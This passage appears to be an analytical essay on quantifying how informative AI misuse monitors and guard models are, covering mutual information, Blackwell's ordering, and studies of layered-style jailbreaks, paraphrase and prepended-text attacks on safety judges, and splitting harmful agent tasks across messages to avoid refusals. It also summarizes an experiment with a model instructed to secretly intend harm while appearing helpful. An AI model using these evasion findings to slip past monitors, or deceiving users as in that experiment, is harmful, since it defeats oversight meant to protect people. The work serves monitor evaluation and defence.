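Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist who studies how programs leak secrets, made the general form of this objection in 2009. In *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, Bultan (2021) works through Smith's example of two programs that each handle a secret number. Say the number has 64 bits and all values are equally likely. The first program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by eight and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last nine bits. Measured by mutual information, the second program leaks slightly more, 9 bits against 8.17. But someone who sees the first program's output has about a one-in-eight chance of guessing the secret in one try, compared with one in 36 quadrillion for the second.

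Smith's remedy is to measure leakage by how much the output improves the chance of a correct first guess. He had in mind an attacker guessing a secret, but here the defender is guessing, and the measure can fail in the other direction. It assigns zero bits to the flag in the running example, because the best guess is the same whether or not a conversation is flagged. Yet a flagged conversation is 83 times as likely to be misuse as an average one, which would matter a great deal to a team that can review a thousand conversations but not a hundred thousand.

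### Two proxies with the same number of bits

Two proxies illustrate the difficulty. Proxy A is the classifier from the running example. Proxy B is an invented rule that catches less misuse but hardly ever flags a benign user. The base rate is still one in 1,000.

| | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 90% | 56% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Mutual information, in bits | 0.0055 | 0.0055 |
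| Flags per 100,000 conversations | 1,089 | 66 |
| Share of flags that are misuse | 8.3% | 85% |
| Chance of misuse without a flag | 0.010% | 0.044% |

Proxies A and B have the same mutual information to within about 0.1%, and Gu's capability score doesn't distinguish them either, but Smith's measure does. With proxy B, the defender's best guess after a flag is "misuse", and the error rate falls from 0.1% to 0.054%, while with proxy A it stays at 0.1%.

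Suppose the defender will accept at most ten wrongly blocked users per 100,000 conversations. Proxy B meets that limit and stops 56 cases of misuse. Proxy A produces a hundred times as many false alarms as the limit allows. If it only flags conversations, without scoring them more finely, the defender can do no better than act on a random one in a hundred flags, a method Axelsson also describes. This stops fewer than one case of misuse on average.

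A stops 34 more cases of misuse than B but wrongly blocks 989 more people. A would therefore be the right choice for a different service where missing one case is at least 29 times as bad as turning away one innocent user.

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) defines when one signal is better than another, whatever the decision-maker uses it for. One experiment is more informative than another if a decision-maker using the first can achieve any result achievable with the second, in every decision problem. For yes-or-no signals about two possible states, Blackwell gave an exact test, which requires the better signal to produce a probability at least as high after a yes and at least as low after a no. The probability after a yes is higher with proxy B (85%, against 8.3% with proxy A), but the probability after a no is lower with proxy A (0.010%, against 0.044% with proxy B), so neither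 proxy is better for every decision.

Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) restates the comparison for two states in terms of the two kinds of error, which in misuse monitoring are false positives and missed misuse. One proxy is at least as good as another for every decision if it catches at least as much misuse at every false-positive rate, allowing for random choices like the one above. If each proxy catches more misuse than the other at some false-positive rates, the choice depends on which rate the defender can tolerate.

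Adding randomness to a signal is another way to see the same ordering. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has an example that fits a monitor with three outputs. Suppose the monitor labels benign conversations "fine" 60% of the time, "unclear" 30% and "suspicious" 10%, and the figures for misuse are 10%, 30% and 60%. If the defender tosses a coin whenever the output is "unclear", the result is a yes-or-no signal that is right 75% of the time. Statisticians call this signal a garbling of the original, because anyone who has the original can produce it by adding randomness. On an even mix of misuse and benign traffic, the garbling lowers mutual information from 0.29 to 0.19 bits. By Blackwell's theorem, one signal is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when the second is a garbling of the first.

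The disguise in the running example passes this test. Randomly discarding two thirds of the original classifier's flags, then randomly flagging 0.7% of the conversations left unflagged, gives a true-positive rate of 30% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the same rates the classifier has on disguised requests. No defender is therefore better off with the weakened signal, however it weighs missed attacks against false alarms. In this case, the drop from 0.0055 to 0.0011 bits ranks the two signals correctly for every defender.

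A drop in bits doesn't always make a proxy less useful to the defender. A garbling of a proxy can't have more mutual information than the original, but Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) stress in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that one proxy can have less mutual information than another at every base rate without being a garbling of it. Suppose one monitor gives an always-correct verdict on 60% of conversations and no verdict on the rest, while a second always gives a verdict and is right 89% of the time. The first carries more information at every base rate, for instance 0.6 bits against 0.5 on an even mix of malicious and benign conversations. But if the defender has to decide every case on that mix, it will be wrong 20% of the time with the first monitor, since it must guess whenever there is no verdict, and 11% of the time with the second.

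For a defender with a firm limit on false alarms, the true-positive rate at that limit is more useful than mutual information, which is measured in bits. Mutual information is more helpful for tracking one proxy over time, or for estimating how much evidence a kind of text contains before anyone has decided how to use it.

### Estimating the bits from a confusion matrix

In practice, researchers estimate mutual information by running a monitor on cases whose true intent they know and counting the outcomes. The resulting table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences is called a confusion matrix. If a cell holds n of the N cases, its row total is r and its column total is c, then that cell contributes

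(n/N) × log₂(n × N / (r × c)),

and the four contributions add up to the estimate. An empty cell contributes nothing. In the running example's 100,000 conversations, the 90 hits contribute 0.00573 bits, the 10 misses −0.00033, the 999 false alarms −0.00123 and the 98,901 correct silences 0.00128. The total is 0.00546 bits, the same as before.

The arithmetic is easy, but the answer describes the mix of cases in the table as well as the monitor. Here is the same classifier, with the same two error rates, at three base rates:

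| Base rate | Entropy of intent, in bits | Information in the flag, in bits | C_ID | Flags that are misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | 0.0055 | 0.48 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 0.00055 | 0.37 | 0.9% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and benign cases, this flag would provide 130 times as many bits as it does in live traffic. Dividing by the entropy narrows this gap, but the score still falls as misuse becomes rarer.

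Even the ranking of two monitors can depend on how common misuse is. Rauh and colleagues give an example of two signals that mirror each other. Applied to monitoring, one signal is a monitor that never raises a false alarm but misses 10% of misuse, and the other is a monitor that catches all misuse but flags 10% of benign users. When misuse and benign use are equally common, both monitors carry 0.76 bits of information. When the base rate of misuse is one in 1,000, the first carries 0.0099 bits and the second 0.0033. The two would therefore score the same on a balanced test, although the first carries three times as much information at the lower base rate.

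The remedy is to take only the two error rates from the test and combine them with the base rate of misuse in real traffic. That base rate is hard to estimate because the defender never sees intent. The error rates and the base rate must also be measured in the same unit. Gu and colleagues warn that a detector that judges single packets faces a different base rate from one that judges whole connections, even on the same traffic. The same is true of monitors that judge messages, conversations or accounts. For example, if a conversation counts as misuse when any message in it is harmful, misuse will usually be a larger share of conversations than of messages.

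Small samples also inflate the estimate of how much a flag tells the defender. The estimate can't be negative, so chance alone makes a worthless flag look slightly informative. On a balanced test of N cases the average excess is about 0.72/N bits, which is negligible for a test of a thousand. Small samples are a bigger problem for measuring the false-positive rate. The main decomposition set of Pramod and colleagues contains 583 benign traces. If proxy B raised no false alarms on a set of that size, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Raising the rate from 0.01% to 0.5% reduces the information the flag provides from 0.0055 bits to 0.0033, and the share of flags that are real from 85% to 10%. A researcher needs thousands of benign conversations to distinguish monitors with these two rates reliably, and tens of thousands to confirm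 a rate as low as 0.01%.

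## Must disguise always lower the information?

In the running example, disguise cut the information in a flag from 0.0055 to 0.0011 bits, but this followed from the example's assumption that the classifier would catch less misuse and raise as many false alarms as before. Wu and colleagues make a more general assumption in the extended version of their game. Under their Assumption B.3, the defender sees a noisy proxy instead of the true intent i. The proxy is drawn from P(proxy | i, s), where s is the composition of disguises, and the mutual information I(i; proxy | s) does not increase with the number of layers, k.

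The "| s" restricts the measure to what the proxy adds for someone who already knows which disguise the attacker used. "Does not increase" includes the case where the information stays constant, so the assumption allows disguises that hide nothing.

Wu and colleagues argue that layers add indirection, paraphrasing and abstraction, which erode surface cues. That is plausible, but they neither derive the assumption from the rest of the game nor test it. Their experiments measure how often disguised requests get through and how much the answers help, not how well a proxy distinguishes one intent from another.

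The next three propositions would hold even if Assumption B.3 were false. One proves that some finite number of layers is best for the attacker, using a separate assumption that answers become less useful as layers accumulate. The concavity result about budgets also assumes the limit on transfer. The remaining proposition, that inflating the estimated frequency of every intent can't lower the estimated risk, requires only arithmetic. Assumption B.3 still matters because it is the only part of the game that describes what a monitor can infer from what it sees.

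### The best argument for the assumption

The best argument is the data processing inequality. Suppose a user's intent X gives rise to a plain request Y, and a disguise turns Y into Z without any further reference to X. The three then form a Markov chain, which means that someone who knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z. The chain rule for mutual information gives two ways to count what Y and Z reveal together:

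I(X; Y, Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z).

If the intent X, the plain request Y and the disguised text Z form a Markov chain X → Y → Z, then I(X;Z|Y) is zero, so I(X;Y) equals I(X;Z) plus I(X;Y|Z), which can't be negative. The disguised text therefore can't carry more information about intent than the plain request did. The same reasoning applies to each further layer of disguise.

For example, suppose intent is equally likely to be harmful or benign, and the plain request is an unambiguous sign of it, giving one bit of information. Each layer of disguise reverses the sign with probability 0.1. After two layers, the sign is wrong if exactly one of them reversed it, which happens with probability 0.18.

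| Layers | Chance that the sign is wrong | Information about intent, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 18% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.008 |

The steady loss comes from the noise. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) covers the stricter results for noisy layers, which remove at least a fixed fraction of the information that reaches them. If each layer has a 10% chance of reversing the signal, at most 64% of the information survives each one. A layer that a reader can undo exactly, such as a code with a known key, removes no information.

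### Layers that consult the intent again

The inequality applies only when each layer works solely on the text before it. In the game, however, the generator receives the intent and the whole set of disguises together and writes one prompt from them, so a two-layer prompt is a new piece of writing rather than a one-layer prompt with something added. In the experiments, Wu and colleagues also told the model that wrote the prompts to make sure each one still entailed the intent. The inequality therefore doesn't rule out a two-layer prompt that reveals more than a one-layer prompt. On the service that forbids baking, for example, a verse might leave it unclear whether the baker is making cake or bread, while a fairy tale in verse might mention the chocolate.

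In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, Tian and Tandon (2026) model disguise as bundling a harmful task with harmless ones. They state that they do not assume the stages from intent to text form a Markov chain.

Even when the chain holds, it only lets us compare a disguise with the same disguise plus another layer. Verse inside a story can't reveal more than the verse alone, but it might reveal more than a good metaphor, which has only one layer. So we can't tell which of two unrelated disguises hides more by counting their layers.

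### When the disguise is a clue

The chain also breaks if attackers disguise their requests and benign users don't, because the decision to use a disguise then depends on intent. Suppose every attacker in the running example adopts the same unusual style, which the defender always recognises. As before, the disguise lowers the true-positive rate to 30%, and the false-positive rate is 1% whatever the style. A defender who uses both the flag and the style has this much information:

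| Benign users who write in the same style | Information in flag and style, in bits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0011 |
| 20% | 0.0034 |
| 4.5% | 0.0055 |
| 1% | 0.0074 |
| 0.1% | 0.0097 |

The defender therefore gets less than the original 0.0055 bits only if more than about 4.5% of benign users write the same way as the attackers.

Extra layers of disguise can make this problem worse for the attacker. If each of three styles appears in 20% of benign conversations, independently of the others, all three appear together in only 0.8%. Each added layer may therefore make the text less revealing but the combination of styles more so, because fewer benign conversations share it.

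This evidence is limited because many people ask chatbots for stories and poems, and a careful attacker would choose a style that honest users like. Misuse is also rare, so if 1% of benign users write in that style, ten in eleven of the people who use it are still innocent.

### What conditioning on the disguise leaves out

Assumption B.3 doesn't count the disguise as evidence at all, because it measures what the proxy adds once the disguise is known. The base game has no benign users, but the same difficulty arises between one forbidden intent and another. By the chain rule,

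I(i; proxy, s) = I(i; s) + I(i; proxy | s).

The left side is everything the defender can learn from the proxy and the disguise together. The assumption concerns only the last term.

In this example, people are equally likely to want to bake a cake or bread. With one layer of disguise, those who want cake always write in verse, and those who want bread always describe a dream. With two layers, everyone describes a dream in verse, and the proxy matches the true intent 90% of the time.

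| | One layer, separate disguises | Two layers, shared disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise alone, I(i; s) | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Added by the proxy, I(i; proxy \| s) | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Total | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |

With separate disguises, the proxy adds no information, however good it is, because anyone who recognises verse already knows that the user wants cake. The shared disguise raises I(i; proxy | s) from 0 to 0.53 bits, which violates Assumption B.3, but the defender is worse off because the total information falls by almost half.

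An attacker could plausibly use a different disguise for each intent. The best-response attacker of Wu and colleagues chooses its disguise separately for each intent, and the disguise that works best against the defence may differ between intents. One fix is to calculate the information as if attackers chose disguises regardless of intent, so that the same mix of intents lies behind every disguise. The measure then describes how well the disguise hides intent in the text and excludes attackers' habits in choosing disguises.

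### Packed programs

Malware analysts face both problems. Packing a program means compressing or encrypting it so that it unpacks itself only when it runs. A scanner that doesn't run the file can read little of the original code. Software companies also pack legitimate programs to protect them from copying.

*When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) found packing in 75% of malicious files from one security vendor's customers, and in as many as 50% of benign ones. At those rates, finding that a file is packed multiplies the odds that it is malicious by only 1.5. If half the files are malicious, knowing whether a file is packed gives about 0.05 bits of information about whether it is malicious.

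Commercial scanners treated packing as much stronger evidence of malice. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 harmless programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many scanners. Of these programs, 553 were each flagged by more than four of the six machine-learning scanners in the study. Packing hid what the programs contained, but it also made the scanners more likely to flag them, in this case wrongly.

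Training data can lead a classifier to mistake packing for a sign of malice. When Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on packed malware and unpacked benign files, it wrongly flagged 99.76% of packed benign files. The rate fell to 16.03% as they raised the share of packed files in the benign training set. *Beyond the Wrapper* (Mohammed and Zhang, 2026) found that at least 85% of the important features in a more recent classifier reflected packing, file metadata or fragments of text, which had little connection to malicious behaviour.

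Another of the 2020 experiments is close to the example of cake and bread. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a classifier on benign files packed with four tools and malware packed with five others. In that training set, the tool alone was enough to identify the class, so the rest of the file added no information about it. They then tested the classifier on files with the tools swapped between the classes. Its accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they had divided the tools, which shows that it had learned to recognise the packing.

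Those figures also show that detection can be very poor even when the information is high. If a classifier is wrong 99.99% of the time on a balanced test, its verdicts still carry more than 0.99 bits of information, because reversing them would make it almost perfect. The defender can use that information only after learning from labelled cases that the verdicts are backwards.

Encrypting a whole program can still leave clues to whether it is malicious. Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that does this, and a classifier trained on its output was right 72.67% of the time. The classifier relied on file size and on entropy, here a measure of how random the bytes look. Benign programs tended to be larger, and encryption didn't change that. Accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance, when those two features were removed and the remaining ones were chosen from a balanced sample.

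### Information that a monitor fails to use

The data processing inequality limits the best possible detector. A fixed classifier, however, may use only a small part of the information in the plain text, so its score can become more or less informative when the text changes. For example, a filter that matches only English baking terms will miss a Hungarian-language request for a cake recipe. If the user rewords the request in English, the filter catches it, even though the text contains no more evidence of intent than before.

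Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose a measure for this situation in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Ordinary mutual information assumes a reader who can carry out any computation. Their measure counts only the reduction in uncertainty that a chosen family of predictors can achieve, and it equals ordinary mutual information when the family includes every possible predictor.

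Their example is a message encrypted with a known public key. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the plain text, so the plain and encrypted versions carry the same mutual information about whatever the reader wants to predict. But a reader with realistic computing power can use almost none of that information until someone decrypts the message. Decryption therefore increases usable information, whereas under the data processing inequality, no processing can increase ordinary mutual information. Wybitul warns about disguises that a small filter can't decode but the model behind it can, and these similarly leave the evidence in the text.

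*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) gives an example of unused information. Amram instructed a small language model to secretly want to harm the user but act helpfully anyway, then filtered out any answers that looked suspicious. GPT-4.1 and the model that wrote the answers then tried to distinguish the remaining answers from ones written without the instruction. Over 30 answers, their AUCs were 0.48 and 0.36, no better than chance.

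Amram then used the base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. It calculated how probable each answer was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description. Comparing the two probabilities over 30 answers gave an AUC of 0.94. The hidden intention came from an AI's instructions, not from a user, and the method requires the defender to describe the suspected intention in advance. Still, the text contained a strong signal that both prompted classifiers missed.

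A fixed classifier's score can also change when the wording changes but the meaning hardly does. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports a test of Llama Guard 3, a guard model, on refusals worded in different ways. Safety scores averaged 0.999 for a standard refusal and 0.959 for one in pirate slang, but the two scores differed by 0.98 on at least one prompt, so the score can be much less stable in a single conversation than the averages suggest.

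### A classifier that allows for disguise

A defender can also model the disguise as part of the inference. Redondo and Ríos Insua (2019) do this for malware in *Protecting from Malware Obfuscation Attacks through Adversarial Risk Analysis*. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender treats the opponent's decision as another uncertain quantity and assigns probabilities to it by analysing the decision from the opponent's point of view.

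The first classifier tested was naive Bayes, which applies Bayes' rule as if a file's features were independent of one another. When it was trained on undisguised files, its accuracy fell by about 31% on malware rewritten by a tool that swaps instructions for equivalent ones. The classifier relies on an estimate of how often malware looks like a given file. That estimate was misleading here because it came only from undisguised malware.

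The new classifier considers the original programs that obfuscation could have turned into the file. If x′ stands for the features it sees and x for those of a possible original, it replaces the probability of x′ given malware with

the sum over all possible x of p(x | malware) × p(the attacker turns x into x′ | x, malware).

The detector assumes that only attackers obfuscate files to avoid detection, so it treats benign files as undisguised. It then chooses the verdict with the higher expected value, given the harm each kind of error does.

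Suppose one conversation in 1,000 on the service that forbids baking is an attempt to get a cake recipe. In data from before anyone used disguises, 0.1% of those attempts and 2% of other conversations are fairy tales. Given a fairy tale, an ordinary classifier would lower the probability of a cake request from 0.1% to 0.005%. If the defender expects half of the people who used to ask plainly to switch to fairy tales, the same fairy tale raises the probability to 2.4%. The two estimates differ only because the defender's model of the attacker has changed.

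Estimating how attackers choose is the hard part. Redondo and Ríos Insua assume that an attacker picks the obfuscation that seems least likely to lead to detection. The defender doesn't know what the attacker believes about the classifier, so it draws those beliefs at random 700 times and counts how often each obfuscation is the best choice. In their model, an attacker can add features but not remove them, so a file with 20 features could have come from more than a million originals. Listing them all is impractical, so Redondo and Ríos Insua used a random sample of 300.

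The new classifier was more accurate than the best version of naive Bayes on obfuscated malware, including when missed attacks were penalized much more heavily than false alarms. The comparison may somewhat overstate its advantage, because the reported results use the best settings from a large search and cover only one obfuscation tool. The benign files also came from clean copies of Windows. Taking benign files at face value works only if the training set contains as many packed benign files as real traffic does. Otherwise, the classifier will make the same mistake as the commercial scanners.

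### When the assumption holds

For Assumption B.3 to follow from the data processing inequality, four conditions have to hold:

- Each new layer works only on the text that the earlier layers produced.
- The comparison is between a disguise and the same disguise with a layer added.
- The choice of disguise doesn't depend on intent, with benign use counted as one of the intents.
- The proxy captures everything the text reveals about intent.

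No real monitor meets the last condition, so for an actual classifier the question has to be settled by measurement. If the monitor only flags or doesn't flag, it is enough to check that an extra layer of disguise doesn't raise the true-positive rate, doesn't lower the false-positive rate, and keeps the true-positive rate at least as high as the false-positive rate. If all three hold, the new flag is a garbling of the old one, so it can't carry more information at any base rate.

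The check requires the false-positive rate on benign users who write in the same layered style. Wu and colleagues could not measure that rate because their attack experiments used only harmful requests.

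## How much do rewording and splitting hide from a monitor that reads one message?

Researchers have tested composition, paraphrase and decomposition on real models by counting refusals, changed verdicts and completed tasks. None of the main studies directly estimates I(intent; proxy), the number of bits the proxy provides about intent, and most report only some of the error rates needed to calculate it.

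### Layering styles

Wu and colleagues tested composition on 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. A language model rewrote each request in one or two of ten styles. The attacker first sent five prompts in each style to find which the target model refused least, then sent 20 prompts per request using the weak points it had found. The defence consisted of the target's own refusals and a filter, a large Llama model that read both the prompt and the answer.

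The acceptance rate is the share of prompts the target doesn't refuse. It overstates the attacker's success, because a model can answer without helping. Wu and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-4.1, rate from 1 to 5 how much each answer would help with the hidden intent. An attempt scores its rating minus 1, or 0 if the filter blocks it, and the average over all attempts is the JR score (for "judge" and "rater"). Their main measure is a binary version, the share of attempts that pass the filter and get a rating above 1. The results for GPT-3.5 were:

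| Styles available | Layers | Acceptance | Binary score | JR score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 58% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 1 | 65% | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1 | 78% | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 2 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The rise from 58% to 78% happened with a single layer of disguise. An attacker who can choose from ten styles will usually find a weaker point than one who can choose from two, even if the ten styles hide the request no better on average. Adding a second layer raised acceptance by only two percentage points. With 2,000 prompts behind each rate, chance alone would produce a gap that size about one time in eight, and more often if prompts for the same request tend to succeed or fail together. The binary score rose from 0.45 to 0.50, but the attacker also had up to 45 pairs of styles to choose from instead of ten single styles. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that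 a wider choice of disguises helps the attacker than that deeper disguises do.

The scores also depend on the AI rater, GPT-4.1, which agreed with human experts on 89% of 600 test cases. It rated 12% of unhelpful answers as helpful and 9% of helpful ones as unhelpful. But half of the cases paired an answer with the wrong question, which is easy to spot, and the rest came from existing datasets, so the rater's error rate on answers written as allegories or haiku is unknown. Successful single-layer answers averaged about 2.6 out of 5 (the JR score divided by the binary score), between "slightly helpful" and "somewhat helpful".

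GPT-3.5 and the other main targets date from 2023 and early 2024, so these figures are out of date. Wu and colleagues also tried single styles on two models from 2025. The binary score was 0.48 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for Llama 4, compared with 0.52 for the older GPT-4. On a second set of harmful requests, it was 0.61 for GPT-4.1 and 0.58 for Llama 4. GPT-4.1 rated its own answers in this test, which may have biased its score. Neither model was tested on two-layer prompts, so the newer results don't measure the effect of adding a second layer.

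### Judging the same content in other words

*Guarding the Meaning* measured how often six open guard models change their verdict when a chatbot's reply is reworded without changing its meaning. Of the replies a model had confidently rated safe, less than 1% had at least one paraphrase that it rated unsafe. Of the replies it had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75%, depending on the model, had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe.

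There are three reasons to discount the alarming second range. A reply counts as flipped if any one of its paraphrases flips, so if a reply had ten paraphrases that flipped independently, a 50% flip rate would mean that each paraphrase flipped only about 7% of the time. The same small language model wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the meaning. Its precision on a standard test of such judgments was just over 90%, so some paraphrases probably did change the meaning. There may also have been few confidently unsafe replies, since one of the rates, 35.71%, is what 5 flips out of 14 would give.

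Training the guard models to score all paraphrases of a reply alike reduced the flips. Averaged over safe, borderline and unsafe replies, the flip rate fell from 45% to 25% for the larger Llama Guard 3 and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian. The improvement was less consistent on styles missing from the training data, such as legalese. Fewer confidently unsafe replies flipped, but more confidently safe ones did, and Granite Guardian's flip rate for these safe replies rose from 19% to 27%.

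In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) avoided changing the meaning of each reply by leaving it unaltered and adding a fixed piece of text before or after it. They gave eight automatic judges 600 replies, half of them harmful and half refusals. For most of the judges, they also measured how often the verdict changed on identical text, since a verdict that changed after text was added might have changed anyway.

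The additions changed few verdicts for most judges. The worst addition flipped 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another guard model, no addition flipped more than 1.2%, and its verdicts were inconsistent on 1.5% of replies even without an addition. GPT-4o-mini, a general chat model, did worst, at 19.9%. New grading instructions that told it to ignore tone and framing cut this to 1.7%.

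The harmful content was still there word for word, so the judges that changed their verdicts had failed to use evidence in the text. Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information describes this gap between what a text contains and what a judge can use. Running Llama Guard 4 again doesn't close the gap, because the addition that fooled it on 12.3% of harmful replies fooled it all three times on 11.9%.

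These tests still don't give a loss in bits. Zhou and colleagues added the reassuring text only to harmful replies, so their results don't show how often a judge would flag benign replies that contain the same text.

Guard models may also have learned the wording of public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested them on requests instead of replies, using 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones. Greater difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because Granite Guardian 3.2-5B lost only 6.3 points on the new prompts. A defender who relies on published accuracy could therefore badly overestimate how informative a guard model's flags are on live traffic.

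### Turning published rates into bits

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) report the full set of rates in *Know Thy Judge*. They gave four safety judges 100 replies, half harmful and half benign, then had a language model retell all 100 as stories. A person who labelled the stories agreed with every original label, so the retelling did not change which replies were harmful.

The judge released with HarmBench, a collection of safety tests, flagged 44 of the 50 harmful replies and 11 of the 50 benign ones in their original form. The confusion-matrix formula gives 0.35 bits of information for those counts. When the same replies were rewritten as stories, the judge flagged 32 harmful and 7 benign ones, which gives 0.20 bits. The table below repeats the calculation for all four judges, with the figure for the original replies first and the figure for stories second. The last column uses the same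 error rates but assumes that one reply in 1,000 is harmful.

| Judge | Harmful replies flagged | Benign replies flagged | Bits, even mix | Bits, 1 in 1,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88% → 64% | 22% → 14% | 0.35 → 0.20 | 0.0014 → 0.0009 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 30% | 10% → 4% | 0.15 → 0.10 | 0.0007 → 0.0006 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% → 98% | 12% → 18% | 0.61 → 0.57 | 0.0027 → 0.0023 |
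| WildGuard | 98% → 88% | 12% → 6% | 0.66 → 0.57 | 0.0029 → 0.0030 |

On the even mix, all four verdicts lose information, from 6% for Llama Guard 3 to 42% for the HarmBench judge. When harm is rare, false alarms matter more, so WildGuard's verdict becomes slightly more informative because its false-positive rate halved. That halving comes from only three benign replies and could easily be chance.

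Three of the judges flagged fewer messages, both harmful and harmless, when they were written as stories, much as they would with higher thresholds. A flag from one of these judges was then stronger evidence of harm, and the absence of a flag was weaker evidence of safety. For WildGuard, a flag multiplied the odds of harm by 15 instead of 8. By Blackwell's test, neither the verdict on stories nor the verdict on plain messages is better for every defender, whereas in the running example disguise made the flag worse for every defender. If a judge gives a score as well as a label, the defender might catch some of the missed harm by using a lower threshold for stories.

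Eiras and colleagues also tried text meant to fool the judge. When they surrounded the original replies with unrelated harmless answers, WildGuard called all 100 replies safe, and a verdict that never varies carries zero bits of information at any base rate. The HarmBench judge still caught 88% of the harmful replies under the same attack, so here too the loss of information depended on the judge.

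All of these bits are about whether a reply is harmful, not about what the user wants.

### Splitting a task across messages

A reworded message still contains the evidence, but a well-split task may leave almost none in any single message. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built a benchmark called DecompBench to test this on agents. It has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated office network, in categories such as financial crime and tampering with audit records. They started with 101 hand-made plans in which no single step achieves the harm. Language models turned these plans into the 253 tasks, then split each task into three to nine subtasks, with an average of about six and a total of 1,522.

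Three guard models checked whether each subtask looked harmless, without seeing the overall task or the neighbouring subtasks. They labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of the subtasks benign. A person who labelled 150 of the subtasks agreed with each guard model at least 94% of the time. This human check matters because one of the three models came from the Qwen3Guard family, which did very badly on new prompts.

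The 97% figure mainly confirms that the benchmark is built as intended, since the model that split the tasks was told to make every part look innocent. The flags on the other 3% could still be useful. If they fell independently, about one task in six would contain at least one flagged subtask. Their usefulness depends on how often the guard models flag ordinary office requests, which Kothamasu and colleagues don't report. If that rate is also 3%, a flag on a single subtask carries no information, but if it is 0.1%, a flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 30.

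Seven agents then attempted the tasks, either whole or split into subtasks. Each agent's memory of the conversation was cleared between subtasks, as if each subtask came from a different account, so the agent decided whether to refuse with only the current subtask in view, as a stateless monitor would. A split task counted as refused if the agent refused any of its subtasks.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
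|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% | 0% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3 | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in 2026, refused only about one in six split tasks, though this was more than the smaller models from the same companies. Their lower completion rates come mostly from tasks they tried and failed, for example because they used a tool incorrectly. Kothamasu and colleagues blame overthinking for much of this. Refusals account for 32% of GPT-5.6-sol's failures on split tasks and 26% of Claude Opus 5's.

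How much refusals drop also depends on the tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of the agents on MT-AgentRisk, an older benchmark whose tasks were not designed to split cleanly. Splitting those tasks cut GPT-5-mini's refusals from 46% to 24% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 55% to 20%. DecompBench therefore shows what happens when a harmful plan divides neatly into routine work, which not every plan does.

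### What the attacker learns from the answers

An attacker who splits a question also has to put the answers back together. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, gave decomposition an information-theoretic form by measuring what the attacker learns in this way. Their measure, impermissible information leakage, compares the attacker's belief in the correct answer to a forbidden question before and after the exchange:

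leakage = p(after) × log₂(p(after) / p(before)).

If the attacker's belief rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 2.9 bits. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the leakage is only 0.03 bits, because the attacker still doesn't believe the answer. Without the first factor, the leakage would be the same in both cases, since belief grows ninefold in each.

In the experiments, a small language model played the attacker and questioned a larger one. The forbidden questions were multiple-choice items on biology and chemistry from a test used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Glukhov and colleagues chose items that Llama Guard 3 flagged when asked directly, then used it as the filter. They compared decomposition with PAIR, a jailbreak method that keeps rewriting one prompt until it works. An attack typically took about six exchanges.

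| Attacker model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama-8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama-8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

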